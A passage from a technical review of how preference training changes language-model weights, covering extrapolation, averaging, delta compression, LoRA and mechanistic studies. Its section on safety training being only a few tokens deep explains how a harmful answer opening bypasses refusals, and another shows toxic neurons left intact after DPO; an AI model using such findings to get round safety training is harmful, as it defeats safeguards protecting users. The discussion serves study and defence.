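A test to separate these causes in preference training would have to start every run from the same SFT model, keep the optimiser, learning rate and number of updates fixed, and vary only the source of the answers. It should also report the norm of Δθ in 32-bit precision.

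### How much each answer teaches

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) proposes another reason why SFT might need larger updates. An SFT answer has no label separating the useful parts from incidental details, so the model has to learn both. Reinforcement learning produces many answers, but the reward helps the model pick out what matters. The paper offers this hypothesis to explain why SFT does worse when very few parameters can change.

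If a model gives each token of a 300-token answer a probability of 50%, memorising the answer means absorbing 300 bits of information. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per answer, as does a preference label per pair, even when another model wrote both answers. This account therefore gives a reason to expect small updates from offline DPO, which the on-policy account doesn't. But DPO's loss depends on the exact tokens in both answers, so the model may still learn incidental differences between them.

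### The geometry of the pretrained weights

According to Zhu and colleagues, the structure of the pretrained weights steers each update away from the directions that the weight matrices stretch most, which are likely to affect the outputs strongly.

To support this, they use a theorem about how far a matrix's dominant directions can rotate. If an update has spectral norm ‖ΔW‖ (the most it can stretch any vector of length 1), and γ is the gap between the last singular value in the dominant group and the next one, then

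sin(rotation angle) ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / γ.

With an update of norm 0.02 and a gap of 2, the dominant directions can rotate by at most about 0.6 degrees. Like the earlier bound on singular values, the theorem assumes a small update, so it can't explain why the update is small. The theorem also applies to SFT. If SFT takes larger steps, we should expect more rotation even if the weights affect the updates in the same way in both kinds of training.

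The direct tests of steering are more informative. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model with RLVR while freezing the weights that were both large and important to the dominant directions. This left about 70% of the weights trainable, and the KL curve and final accuracy closely matched those from full training. They also compared ordinary LoRA with PiSSA, a variant that starts its trainable matrices in the dominant directions. PiSSA gave no clear improvement and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates. These results are decent evidence that RLVR doesn't need large movements in those directions and may become unstable when a method forces them.

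Zhu and colleagues offer the scrambling experiment, described earlier, as evidence that geometry causes the pattern of changed weights. In the layers they rotated or shuffled, the changed weights overlapped with those of an ordinary run no more than they would by chance.

The test doesn't isolate the effect of steering away from dominant directions, because the edits leave much of the relevant geometry intact. Multiplying a matrix by a rotation preserves its singular values and rotates its dominant directions with it. The rotation changes how the same function is spread over the matrix's individual entries.

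Under plain gradient descent, training the rotated model would change its function in exactly the same way as training the original. The update would be in rotated coordinates, though, so the changed entries would no longer line up. Adam and bf16 complicate this because Adam rescales and bf16 rounds each entry separately. The loss of overlap therefore shows that the pattern depends on the weights' coordinates. To test for steering, researchers could undo the rotation on the update after training and check whether it matches the update from the ordinary run.

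As the discussion of the Fisher bound showed, geometry doesn't explain why the updates are small, but it may still explain why RLVR changes some parts of a matrix more than others.

### Offline preference training

The on-policy explanation fits RLHF best, where the model generates its own answers throughout training. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, often generated by several other models. Even if the SFT model generated all of them, they become less on-policy as training changes the model.

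Mukherjee and colleagues argue that SFT on the same data can make up for this. If the SFT stage teaches the model to write answers like the preferred ones, those answers are already familiar when DPO begins. DPO also compares two answers, so features they share tend to cancel in the gradient. If another model wrote both, for example, DPO pushes the trained model toward that model's general style less than SFT would. The cancellation is weaker when a strong model wrote the preferred answers and a weak one wrote the rejected ones.

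Unfamiliar pairs may even make DPO stop learning early. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) warns that when both answers are very unlikely under the model, the first few updates can change their probability ratios so much that the loss flattens and the gradients become small before the model has properly learned to tell good answers from bad ones. A small weight change in such a run could be a sign of failed training rather than an efficient update. The paper recommends a short round of SFT before DPO.

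The published weight counts don't clearly show that familiar data makes updates sparser. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO from the Tülu 3 8B SFT model, training on mathematics answers from a different model, Eurus-2, changed fewer than half as many weights as training on the usual Tülu preference data. The mathematics data covers a narrower subject, and the runs may have differed in length, but unfamiliar answers don't always produce denser updates.

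The SimPO models give a similar result. Meng and colleagues trained the Instruct versions on answers sampled from the starting model and the Base versions on UltraFeedback answers from other models. By the strictest count, more weights changed in the Instruct version than in the Base version, for both Llama 3 and Mistral. The starting models differ, and the training settings may too, so this doesn't show that on-policy data makes more weights change. But the Base results suggest that offline preference training can leave most stored weights unchanged even without on-policy answers.

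The SimPO runs by Shenfeld and colleagues changed the model's outputs much more than on-policy training did, but they used learning rates 20 to 180 times the common DPO rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. At the common rate, a weight can't move very far even if every step pushes it in the same direction. The low learning rate is therefore a better-supported explanation for small weight changes in offline DPO than where the answers come from.

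## What can be done with so small a weight difference?

Researchers have amplified the weight difference between an SFT model and its aligned version, reduced it by averaging the two models' weights, added it to other models and compressed it to a fraction of its size, mostly without further training. Several of these methods work only because the difference is small.

### Extrapolation beyond the aligned model

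Zheng and colleagues call their method ExPO, short for model extrapolation. It continues in a straight line from the SFT model θ₀ through the aligned model θ₁ and out the other side:

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀) = θ₁ + αΔθ.

With α = 0.3, every weight moves another 30% of the distance it moved in training. Zheng and colleagues got the idea from averaging model weights. An average of an SFT model and its aligned version usually scores between the two, so they supposed that the aligned model might itself be an average of the SFT model and a better model that nobody had trained. Choosing α = 0.3 means assuming that training covered 77% of the distance to that better model.

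Their theoretical argument uses a first-order Taylor expansion. Let Ω(θ) be a score for how well a model with weights θ satisfies human preferences. For a short extrapolation,

Ω(θ₁ + αΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α ∇Ω(θ₁)·Δθ.

The last product is the slope of the score along Δθ at the point where training stopped. If it is positive, moving a little further along Δθ improves the model. Zheng and colleagues expect a positive slope because training presumably raised the score all the way from θ₀ to θ₁. The argument also needs Δθ to be small. They attribute this to regularisation, but the argument would work just as well if a low learning rate kept Δθ small.

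The approximation holds if the slope hardly changes over the extra distance. That depends on how sharply the score curves, so a weight difference that is small relative to the weights isn't enough to guarantee it. A score can also end a run higher than it started but already be falling, in which case extrapolation makes the model worse. Only a test can show whether a given run stopped before or after the peak.

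### Tests on twelve open models

Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to twelve open models with public SFT checkpoints. For each model, they tried five values of α from 0.1 to 0.5, scored the resulting answers to held-out UltraFeedback prompts with an open reward model, and kept the value with the best score. None of the twelve had been trained with that reward model or its labels. For a 7B model, the search needs one 24 GB GPU, far less than training.

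The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as both judge and baseline. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

| Model | Training | Length-controlled win rate | After ExPO | Gain (points) | Gain without length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B alpha | DPO | 10.0% | 13.6% | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | DPO | 13.2% | 14.0% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
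| Tülu 2 7B | DPO | 10.2% | 11.7% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Tülu 2 13B | DPO | 15.5% | 17.6% | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Tülu 2 70B | DPO | 21.2% | 25.7% | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| Snorkel 7B | repeated DPO | 24.0% | 26.4% | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Iter | repeated DPO | 36.0% | 37.8% | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Starling 7B alpha | RLHF | 18.3% | 19.5% | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Starling 7B beta | RLHF | 25.8% | 26.4% | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | RLHF | 4.0% | 4.3% | 0.3 | 1.5 |
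| InternLM2 7B | RLHF | 18.3% | 22.7% | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 20B | RLHF | 24.9% | 27.2% | 2.4 | 10.1 |

Every model improved, but half of them gained fewer than two points with length control. The gain without length control was larger for all twelve models, and for InternLM2 20B it was more than four times as large. ExPO therefore probably amplifies the tendency to write longer answers, among other things. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.66. Average scores on six academic tests rose slightly overall, so the extra change to the weights doesn't seem to have damaged general abilities much.

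### DPO on a fifth of the data

In a controlled experiment, Zheng and colleagues ran DPO on different fractions of UltraFeedback, starting each time from the same Zephyr SFT model, which had a length-controlled win rate of 8.7%. They then extrapolated each resulting model.

| Share of the data | After DPO | After ExPO | Gain from DPO (points) | Gain from ExPO (points) | ExPO gain ÷ DPO gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
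| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% | 0.4 | 5.6 | 14 |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% | 1.7 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% | 4.2 | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% | 8.6 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

ExPO raised the AlpacaEval score of the model trained on 20% of the data from 12.9% to 21.3%, well above the fully trained model's 17.3% without ExPO. With ExPO, the fully trained model still scored about a point lower, but AlpacaEval has only 805 questions, so a gap that small could be chance.

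In *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, the published version of this work, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the short run as 20% of the training steps and present ExPO mainly as a way to finish a partly trained model with little compute. They start from the observation that alignment changes the weights only slightly and adds no new knowledge.

We can check the first-order argument against the bottom row, where α is known. Zheng and colleagues released a version of the fully trained model extrapolated with α = 0.3. DPO had raised the length-controlled win rate by 8.6 points, so a straight line predicts a further 0.3 × 8.6 = 2.6 points. The measured gain was 2.8. Without length control, the predicted gain is 3.0 points and the measured gain was 3.3. Over this short distance, the win rate rose about as fast per unit of weight change as it had on average during training.

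The short runs look less like this. On a straight line, the 20% model would have needed an α of 2 to gain 8.4 points, and the 5% model would have needed 14. A long extrapolation is also noisier than more training, because it amplifies each weight's random movement as much as its steady drift, whereas over a longer run the drift grows faster than the random movement. The 20% model still beat the fully trained one, which suggests the rest of the full run was less useful than the first fifth.

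In the model trained on 40% of the data, even a very small α made the answers much longer without a lasting increase in reward. Zheng and colleagues blame length bias. The preferred answers in UltraFeedback average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so a model can reduce the DPO loss partly by writing more. The researchers think that with only 5% or 10% of the data, the direction of the weight change was too inaccurate for extrapolation to raise the reward as much. The best average reward on the held-out prompts was 4.79 for the 5% model and 5.82 for the 10% model, compared with 6.08 for the 20% model.

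Raising the learning rate or training for more epochs on the same 20% of the data increased the reward a little before extrapolation, but the original settings followed by ExPO still reached a higher reward. ExPO helped these more heavily trained models less, and their answers grew longer at small values of α. So a larger Δθ isn't necessarily better for extrapolation.

When α is small, rounding can erase part of the extrapolation. If a weight moved by one bf16 gap during training, ExPO with α = 0.3 adds 0.3 of a gap, and saving the result in bf16 rounds the weight back to its trained value. A weight that moved two gaps gains 0.6 of a gap, which rounds up to a whole one. In a short run at a low learning rate, few of the larger weights move two gaps, so ExPO in bf16 with α = 0.3 would act mainly on small weights. FP16 has finer spacing and would preserve more of the change.

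### Where extrapolation fails

ExPO depends on how the two models are related. Zheng and colleagues tried it on four other kinds of pair, with α between 0.1 and 0.5:

| First model | Second model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base | its instruction-tuned version | worse |
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 | Mistral Instruct v0.2, from a different base model | easily collapses |
| OpenChat 3.5 | a later OpenChat from the same base model | no benefit |
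| Gemma 7B Instruct | Gemma 1.1 7B Instruct, from the same base model | no benefit |

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the first pair fails because SFT doesn't directly optimise for human preferences. It may also fail because SFT typically changes the weights much more than preference training does, so the same α moves the model further and the first-order approximation is more likely to break down. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

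In the last two pairs, the second model scores higher than the first but probably wasn't trained from it, so the score may peak between the two models and already be falling at the second. Continuing in the same direction would then lower the score further.

The tests show that, according to automatic evaluators, many alignment runs stopped short of the best point along the direction in which they moved the weights. Human judges might not agree, especially about the longer answers. The tests also don't show that behaviour changes linearly with the weights in general, since they cover only one line per model over a limited distance, and the reward eventually peaks along that line.

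### Averaging nearby models

If α is negative, the same formula gives a weighted average. With λ = 1 + α, it becomes

θ = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁,

where λ = 0 is the SFT model, λ = 1 is the aligned model and anything in between is an average of the two.

Averaging the weights of two networks can easily produce a network that doesn't work, even when both compute the same function. For example, averaging an attention head's value and output matrices with the sign-reversed copies from section three gives matrices of zeros, so the averaged head outputs only zeros.

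Two models that are close together along a smooth path avoid this. If the second derivative of the loss along the straight line between them never exceeds M in size, then by a standard result the loss at the midpoint differs from the average of the two endpoint losses by at most Md²/8, where d is the distance between the models. Halving the distance cuts this limit to a quarter. Researchers call two models linearly connected if the loss stays low all the way along the line between them.

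Averaging can also recover skills lost during alignment. Suppose the reward rises in proportion to λ. If the SFT model was already at its best on some older skill, the loss of that skill has a slope of 0 at λ = 0, so it grows roughly with λ². Halfway between the models, we keep half of the reward gain but suffer only about a quarter of the skill loss. Extrapolating to λ = 1.3 increases the reward gain to 130% of the original, but increases the skill loss to about 169%.

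In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin and colleagues tested averaging by interpolating between the weights from before and after RLHF. Plain averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and retained skills than the other ways to reduce forgetting that they tested, and using different averaging ratios for different layers improved it further. Real skills may not follow a quadratic exactly, but the trade-off was favourable in the way the example suggests.

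A weight difference can also help a model other than the one it came from. *ParamΔ for Direct Mixing* (2025) adds the difference between a post-trained model and its base model to a newer base model. The paper reports that adding the difference from the 70B Llama 3 models to the Llama 3.1 base model reached, on average, about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 instruction model's performance. The base model could presumably achieve some of that score by itself. The difference also includes changes from SFT, so it is much more than a preference update.

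Lin (2025), a different Lin from the one cited for the RLHF study, ran controlled experiments on this kind of transfer and found that it works best when the two base models are linearly connected. The transferred difference also gave later fine-tuning a better and more efficient starting point. A small Δθ helps, but the new model's weights must also play roughly the same roles as the old model's, or the change will alter the wrong weights.

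### Compressing the difference

Anyone who serves many versions of one model could store the original once, plus a compressed weight difference for each version. Two methods from 2023 and 2024 show that even crude compression can work.

DARE, from *Language Models are Super Mario* by Yu and colleagues (2023), sets a random share p of the entries in Δθ to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). At p = 90%, one entry in ten is kept, at ten times its original size. This keeps the average effect on a layer's output the same but adds noise. If the entries' contributions to an output have unrelated signs, the noise is typically three times as large as their total. If 4,096 equal contributions all have the same sign, the noise is only about 5% of their total.

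The SFT models that Yu and colleagues tested still lost little performance at such rates. Either the useful changes mostly pushed in the same direction, or Δθ contributed so little compared with the original weights that noise three times as large as its contribution did little harm. The second explanation requires a small Δθ and fits their finding that DARE works poorly when fine-tuning has changed the weights a lot.

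*BitDelta* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the sign of each entry in the weight difference, with one shared scale for each matrix. The scale is first set to the average size of the entries, which minimises the squared error, and then adjusted in a short calibration. If the entries follow a bell curve, the compressed update has a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with the original and loses 36% of its squared length. Chat models compressed this way performed close to the originals. Like DARE, BitDelta was tested mainly on the whole difference from a base model.

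A preference update may not need lossy compression. By the strictest count in section two, DPO left 76% of Tülu 3 8B's stored weights unchanged. If each changed weight moved to a neighbouring bf16 value, we would need to record only which weights moved and in which direction. This record would restore the aligned model exactly. With an efficient code, it would take slightly more than one bit per weight, or about 1 GB for the whole model instead of 16 GB. Weights that moved further would add to the total.

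### Low-rank adapters in reinforcement learning

LoRA limits the size of an update from the start of training, instead of compressing it afterward, by making the update the product BA of two thin matrices. If the frozen matrix W₀ is m × n and the rank is r, B and A together have r(m + n) trainable numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 1, that is 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

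*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) is the report mentioned in section two, in which rank-1 adapters matched full training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) are sensibly cautious in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, where they describe the match as holding in certain cases.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* goes much further, training an 8B Qwen2.5 model to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 13 trained numbers (26 bytes in bf16) shared across many matrices. The model could already solve most of these problems, so the result is better evidence of how few numbers it takes to bring out an existing ability than of how few it takes to teach a new one.

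These results come from RLVR. Small adapters might work in preference training too, because a preference label carries no more information than a pass-or-fail reward. But preferences cover tone, length and safety across very different prompts, so we can't infer from success on a narrow set of mathematics problems how large an adapter preference training would need.

The choice of starting matrices also matters. Standard LoRA starts with a random A and with B at zero. PiSSA builds A and B from the directions that W₀ stretches most, and MiLoRA from those it stretches least. Both methods subtract the product of their starting matrices from the frozen weights, so the model initially behaves as before. They tend to outperform standard LoRA in SFT.

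In RLVR, the ranking reverses. Zhang and colleagues tested PiSSA and MiLoRA with DAPO on mathematics problems, and the reward collapsed in both. Both also had much larger gradients and KL divergence than standard LoRA. Zhu and colleagues attributed PiSSA's poor results to its focus on dominant directions, which RLVR tends to avoid. That would not explain MiLoRA's collapse, since MiLoRA starts from the least dominant directions.

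A single step of plain gradient descent shows one likely cause. If G is the gradient for the full matrix, the first step changes W by approximately

−η(G AᵀA + B Bᵀ G).

In standard LoRA, B is zero, so the second term vanishes, and the random A has roughly unit scale. In PiSSA, both terms are present, and each is multiplied by the largest singular values of W₀. If these are around 20, each term is about 20 times as large as at unit scale. Zhang and colleagues blame both this scaling and the choice of directions. The scaling explains PiSSA's results better than MiLoRA's, because MiLoRA uses the smallest singular values in the matrix, which would shrink the step if they are below 1.

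Their remedy keeps B at zero and fills A with perpendicular unit vectors taken from either end of the list. Both versions trained stably and beat standard LoRA in their experiments. An adapter can therefore start from the dominant input directions without collapsing, so PiSSA's failure is weaker evidence that RLVR has to avoid them. Hanqing Zhu, who was lead author on the earlier paper, also co-wrote this one.

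### Full-rank updates and rank-1 adapters

The success of rank-1 adapters is compatible with the near-full rank of the updates measured in section two, because rank counts even tiny changes and doesn't show which directions are needed for the improvement.

Suppose an update to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has one useful direction, with a singular value of 1, plus random noise of about 0.001 in every entry. The update has full rank, and the noise makes up half of its squared length. But the noise is spread over so many directions that its largest singular value is only about 0.06. An input of length 1 along the useful direction changes the output by about 1, while the noise changes the output by about 0.03 for a typical input of that length. A rank-1 adapter could reproduce the useful part and leave out the other 999 directions.

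Even large weight changes may not matter if they only affect directions that a layer's inputs don't span. If the inputs span only 10 of 1,000 possible directions, a rank-10 update can produce any linear change in the layer's outputs on those inputs. Adding a matrix that maps all of those inputs to zero can raise the update's rank to 1,000 without changing the outputs.

Ordinary training doesn't minimize the rank of the weight update. Adam rescales each entry separately, and noisy gradients and bf16 rounding scatter small changes across the matrix. LoRA finds a different update because its low-rank constraint rules out most of those changes. A full-rank update from DPO therefore doesn't prove that preference training needs thousands of directions, though DPO may still need more than one, even if a rank-1 update succeeded in RLVR.

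## Does a small weight change mean a small or shallow change in behaviour?

A small Δθ does not necessarily mean a small change in behaviour, because the effect of a weight change depends on its direction as well as its size. Zheng and colleagues observe that alignment hardly changes the weights and also claim that it adds no new knowledge. Others assume that later training can easily undo such a change. The size of the weight change alone is not enough to establish either conclusion.

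### Small changes that add up

Suppose a single unit in a network has 4,096 inputs, each either 1 or −1, and weights of typical size 0.02. The unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. The products have unrelated signs, so most of them cancel, and a typical output is √4,096 × 0.02, or about 1.3. If every weight then moves by 10⁻⁴, upward where its input is 1 and downward where its input is −1, each change raises the output, for a total increase of 4,096 × 10⁻⁴, or about 0.41. A 0.5% change in the weights has therefore changed the output by about a third of its typical size.

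If the same movements had random signs, the output would typically shift by only 64 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.0064. Coordinated movements therefore have 64 times the effect, and this factor grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

Training coordinates the weight changes automatically, because the gradient for each weight contains that weight's input as a factor. On any one example, all the weights therefore move in directions that change the output the same way. The UltraFeedback epoch from section six can also move a weight by 10⁻⁴, which is large enough not to be lost to bf16 rounding in a weight of 0.02.

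For an input whose signs are unrelated to those of the first input, the changes mostly cancel, and the output again shifts by about 0.0064. A small update can therefore change a model's response to one kind of input a lot while barely changing its responses to most others.

A shift of 0.41 can be enough to change an answer. Suppose a model prefers "Sure" to "Sorry" as its first word by 55% to 45%. If the full shift carries through to the log-odds between the two words, in favour of "Sorry", those percentages reverse, and the rest of the answer follows from a different first word. In a real network, many units in dozens of layers shift at once.

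### How DPO reduces toxic text

The MLP blocks of a transformer show how such changes can combine. Each neuron i in a block has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. For incoming activations x, the block's output is

Σ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x).

Here σ is the block's activation function, not the sigmoid from the DPO loss. The better x matches a neuron's key, the more of its value vector the neuron adds to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer.

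*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* looked for the neurons behind toxic text in GPT-2 medium. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the model's last-layer activations, and it separated toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. They picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the classifier's weight vector. Many of these raised the probability of swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations cut the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305, on an automated scale from 0 to 1.

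Next they ran DPO on the pretrained model, with no SFT stage, using toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Training stopped after about 6,000 pairs. Toxicity fell to 0.208, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

The toxic value vectors were almost unchanged, but their neurons fired less because DPO had shifted the residual stream in earlier layers, so that it no longer matched those neurons' keys as well. The shift came from small changes to many value vectors, mostly those of neurons that were inactive on these prompts. Inactive neurons can contribute because GPT-2's activation function usually gives them a slightly negative output instead of zero. If 1,000 of them each have an activation of −0.1 and DPO moves each value vector by −0.001 along some direction, together they add 0.1 in that direction.

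When the researchers reactivated the toxic neurons after DPO, toxicity returned to 0.458, about the same as before DPO. In this model, DPO had left the components that produce toxic text in place and changed the computation to bypass them.

The researchers suspect that the KL term made DPO spread the change so thinly. Adam's rescaling of the gradients offers a simpler explanation.

A later study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, challenged part of this account. It tested four pretrained models by activation patching, which here meant running the original model with the activations of chosen neurons set to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, patching those neurons should have reproduced most of the fall in toxicity. The table gives the share of DPO's reduction that patching reproduced. I calculated the last column from the study's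 toxicity scores.

| Model | Patching the 256 most toxic neurons | Patching all neurons that moved away from toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% | 117% |

So reduced activation in toxic neurons explains at most a quarter of the effect, and much less in two of the models. DPO shifted activations across all the MLP neurons, with between 52% and 58% moving in a direction that lowers toxicity and the rest moving the opposite way. The last column includes only the shifts that lower toxicity, which is probably why two of its figures exceed 100%. The researchers selected those neurons because they moved in that direction, so the good match is partly a result of the selection.

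The later study also found that tiny weight changes add up to a large effect, but it differs on how they do so. It also showed that behaviour can change a lot without any change to the weights. Editing GPT-2's activations while it was running lowered toxicity to 0.123, compared with 0.210 after DPO, although the text then overlapped less with real Wikipedia sentences.

### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and aligned models token by token. They had the aligned model answer a question by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the aligned model's choice.

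Over 1,000 questions, the base model ranked the aligned model's chosen token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Across three pairs of 7B models, Lin and colleagues found that 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Most of these set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". The two models usually agreed on names and facts, and they differed less as an answer went on.

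The comparison covers more than preference alignment. Llama 2 Chat went through both SFT and RLHF, but the aligned models in the other two pairs, Vicuna and Mistral Instruct, went through only SFT.

The percentages can also make the change sound smaller than it is. At each position, the base model is given the aligned model's text so far, including a good opening that it might never have written. If 22.3% of tokens differ from the base model's first choice and the differences fall at random, a base model answering by itself would depart from the aligned answer before the fifth token on average. In a 300-token aligned answer, about 67 tokens would differ from the base model's first choice. Some of the agreement is unavoidable, because spelling and grammar often leave only one sensible next token.

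Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour by prompting base models with instructions and three example answers in the style of an assistant. On their own benchmark, the prompted models matched or beat Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat. This supports their view that base models already have much of what an assistant needs, at least for the kinds of question they tested.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

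The difference between base and aligned models is especially uneven across the answer when the request is harmful. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 330 harmful instructions, and the model began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. They also measured the KL divergence between the aligned and base models at each token of a harmful answer, and found it was far higher over the first few tokens than later on.

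Those first few tokens have a large effect on whether the rest of the answer is harmful. When Qi and colleagues started a base model's answer with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2 7B, depending on the phrase. For Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. These models had already learned from pretraining how text tends to continue after a refusal.

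Ordinary training does little to change how a model behaves after the opening of its answer. RLHF rewards only answers the model writes itself. Once nearly every answer to a harmful request begins with a refusal, the model hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so RLHF can't train it on what to do after one. SFT has a similar gap, because people don't naturally write examples that start to comply and then refuse.

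The weakness shows when something makes the model's answer begin differently from usual. To address this, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples of answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. They cut off the harmful start at a random point, up to 100 tokens in, and left it out entirely half the time. They also mixed in ordinary instructions, paired with the original model's answers, to preserve its other behaviour.

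In tests where an answer had started badly, the original model gave harmful content 42% to 57% of the time, compared with 3% to 5% after the extra training. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Safety behaviour can therefore extend much further into an answer if the training data contain examples of recovery.

Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with base models, so some of the pattern may come from SFT. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly DPO itself suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Training with a staged curriculum suppressed them about three times as much in total as standard DPO did. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. Standard DPO seems to have had some effect that far into the answer, but presenting the data in stages had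 a much larger one.

"A few tokens deep" describes where the output probabilities change, and the model may still represent harm much further into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations partway through a harmful answer can reveal that the content is harmful, and do so more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is strong mainly when researchers insert a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and is much weaker at ordinary tokens.

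### Does alignment add knowledge?

The claim that alignment adds no knowledge usually goes back to LIMA, a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model on about 1,000 carefully chosen examples and got a capable assistant. From this they proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use. LIMA used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so it did not directly test preference training.

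Lin and colleagues' token counts fit this hypothesis for style, but the evidence on reasoning and facts fits it less well. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned models of several sizes and families on tasks such as mathematics and multi-step questions. Style and formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, but task performance kept rising with more data, roughly as a power law. The models could also learn facts from after their pretraining cutoff and use them in later tasks.

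*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the part of alignment that only restyles a base model's choice of tokens, and added only that part to the base model. In a 7B model, this reduced measured toxicity to zero. It also raised accuracy on school mathematics by 10.3 percentage points, to 14.0%, and the TruthfulQA score by 32 points, to 66%. The fully aligned model still did better on both benchmarks, so restyling accounted for only part of its improvement.

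In experiments with a 1B OLMo 2 model, *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that a small amount of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was enough to teach the form of an answer, while the reasoning improved during reinforcement learning. The rewards were verifiable, so preference training may behave differently. But reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also tends to leave most stored weights unchanged, so a sparse update may change more than style.

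The distance the weights move doesn't show whether the change in behaviour is small or shallow. The unit at the start of this section learned a strong response to one input pattern through a 0.5% change in its weights, and its other responses hardly changed. A new association between a name and a date could require just as small a change. Facts also need little space. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, so the 1 GB record of a DPO update described in section eight would have room for more than 200 million such numbers.

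Whether a model learns new facts from DPO depends on the data. If the preferred answers consistently give the right date for an event and the rejected answers give a wrong one, the model can lower its loss by learning the date. If the pairs differ only in politeness, learning new facts doesn't lower the loss.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaces the hypothesis with one we can measure without using weight distance. It defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, and measures how much shorter that program gets when it can use a pretrained model. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough to adapt pretrained models to mathematics, translation and instruction following.

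The same study compared checkpoints from different stages of training. Reaching a high score often took a program of megabytes or even gigabytes after pretraining alone, but less than a kilobyte after post-training. So post-training can make an ability far easier to use even if the ability was already within reach. To find out whether preference training also taught a model a particular fact, testing the model on that fact before and after training would be more informative than measuring Δθ.

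### Reversion towards pretraining

Subtracting Δθ restores the SFT model exactly, so if Δθ is short, a small update could undo it. But later training would have to move the weights in the direction opposite to Δθ. In a model with 8 billion weights, a random update as long as Δθ would typically cancel or reinforce only about 0.001% of it. If later training often weakens alignment, its update must therefore be related to Δθ, and the small size of Δθ isn't enough to explain the weakening.

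Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose one such relation. They treat a language model as a compression program, because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. Suppose it compresses a huge pretraining dataset D₁ and a small alignment dataset D₂ together, and we then add a little new data. Their theorem says that

rate of loss on D₂ ≈ (|D₁| / |D₂|) × rate of loss on D₁,

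up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger, compression of the alignment data gets worse about 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches more. They call the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

The theorem has no term for the learning rate or the distance between the models. It also treats all the data as a single pool, regardless of training order, even though alignment comes after pretraining and recent examples may influence a model far more than their share of the data suggests. So even if the theorem is right about data, it gives no reason to expect a model whose weights changed less to revert sooner.

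Ji and colleagues tested whether models resist alignment. They saved three checkpoints from an SFT run, then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones (backward). Backward training gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly, as with 0.1719 against 0.1721. They take this as evidence of resistance. However, the two directions use different answers, and if earlier checkpoints write more predictable text, the backward loss would be lower even without any resistance.

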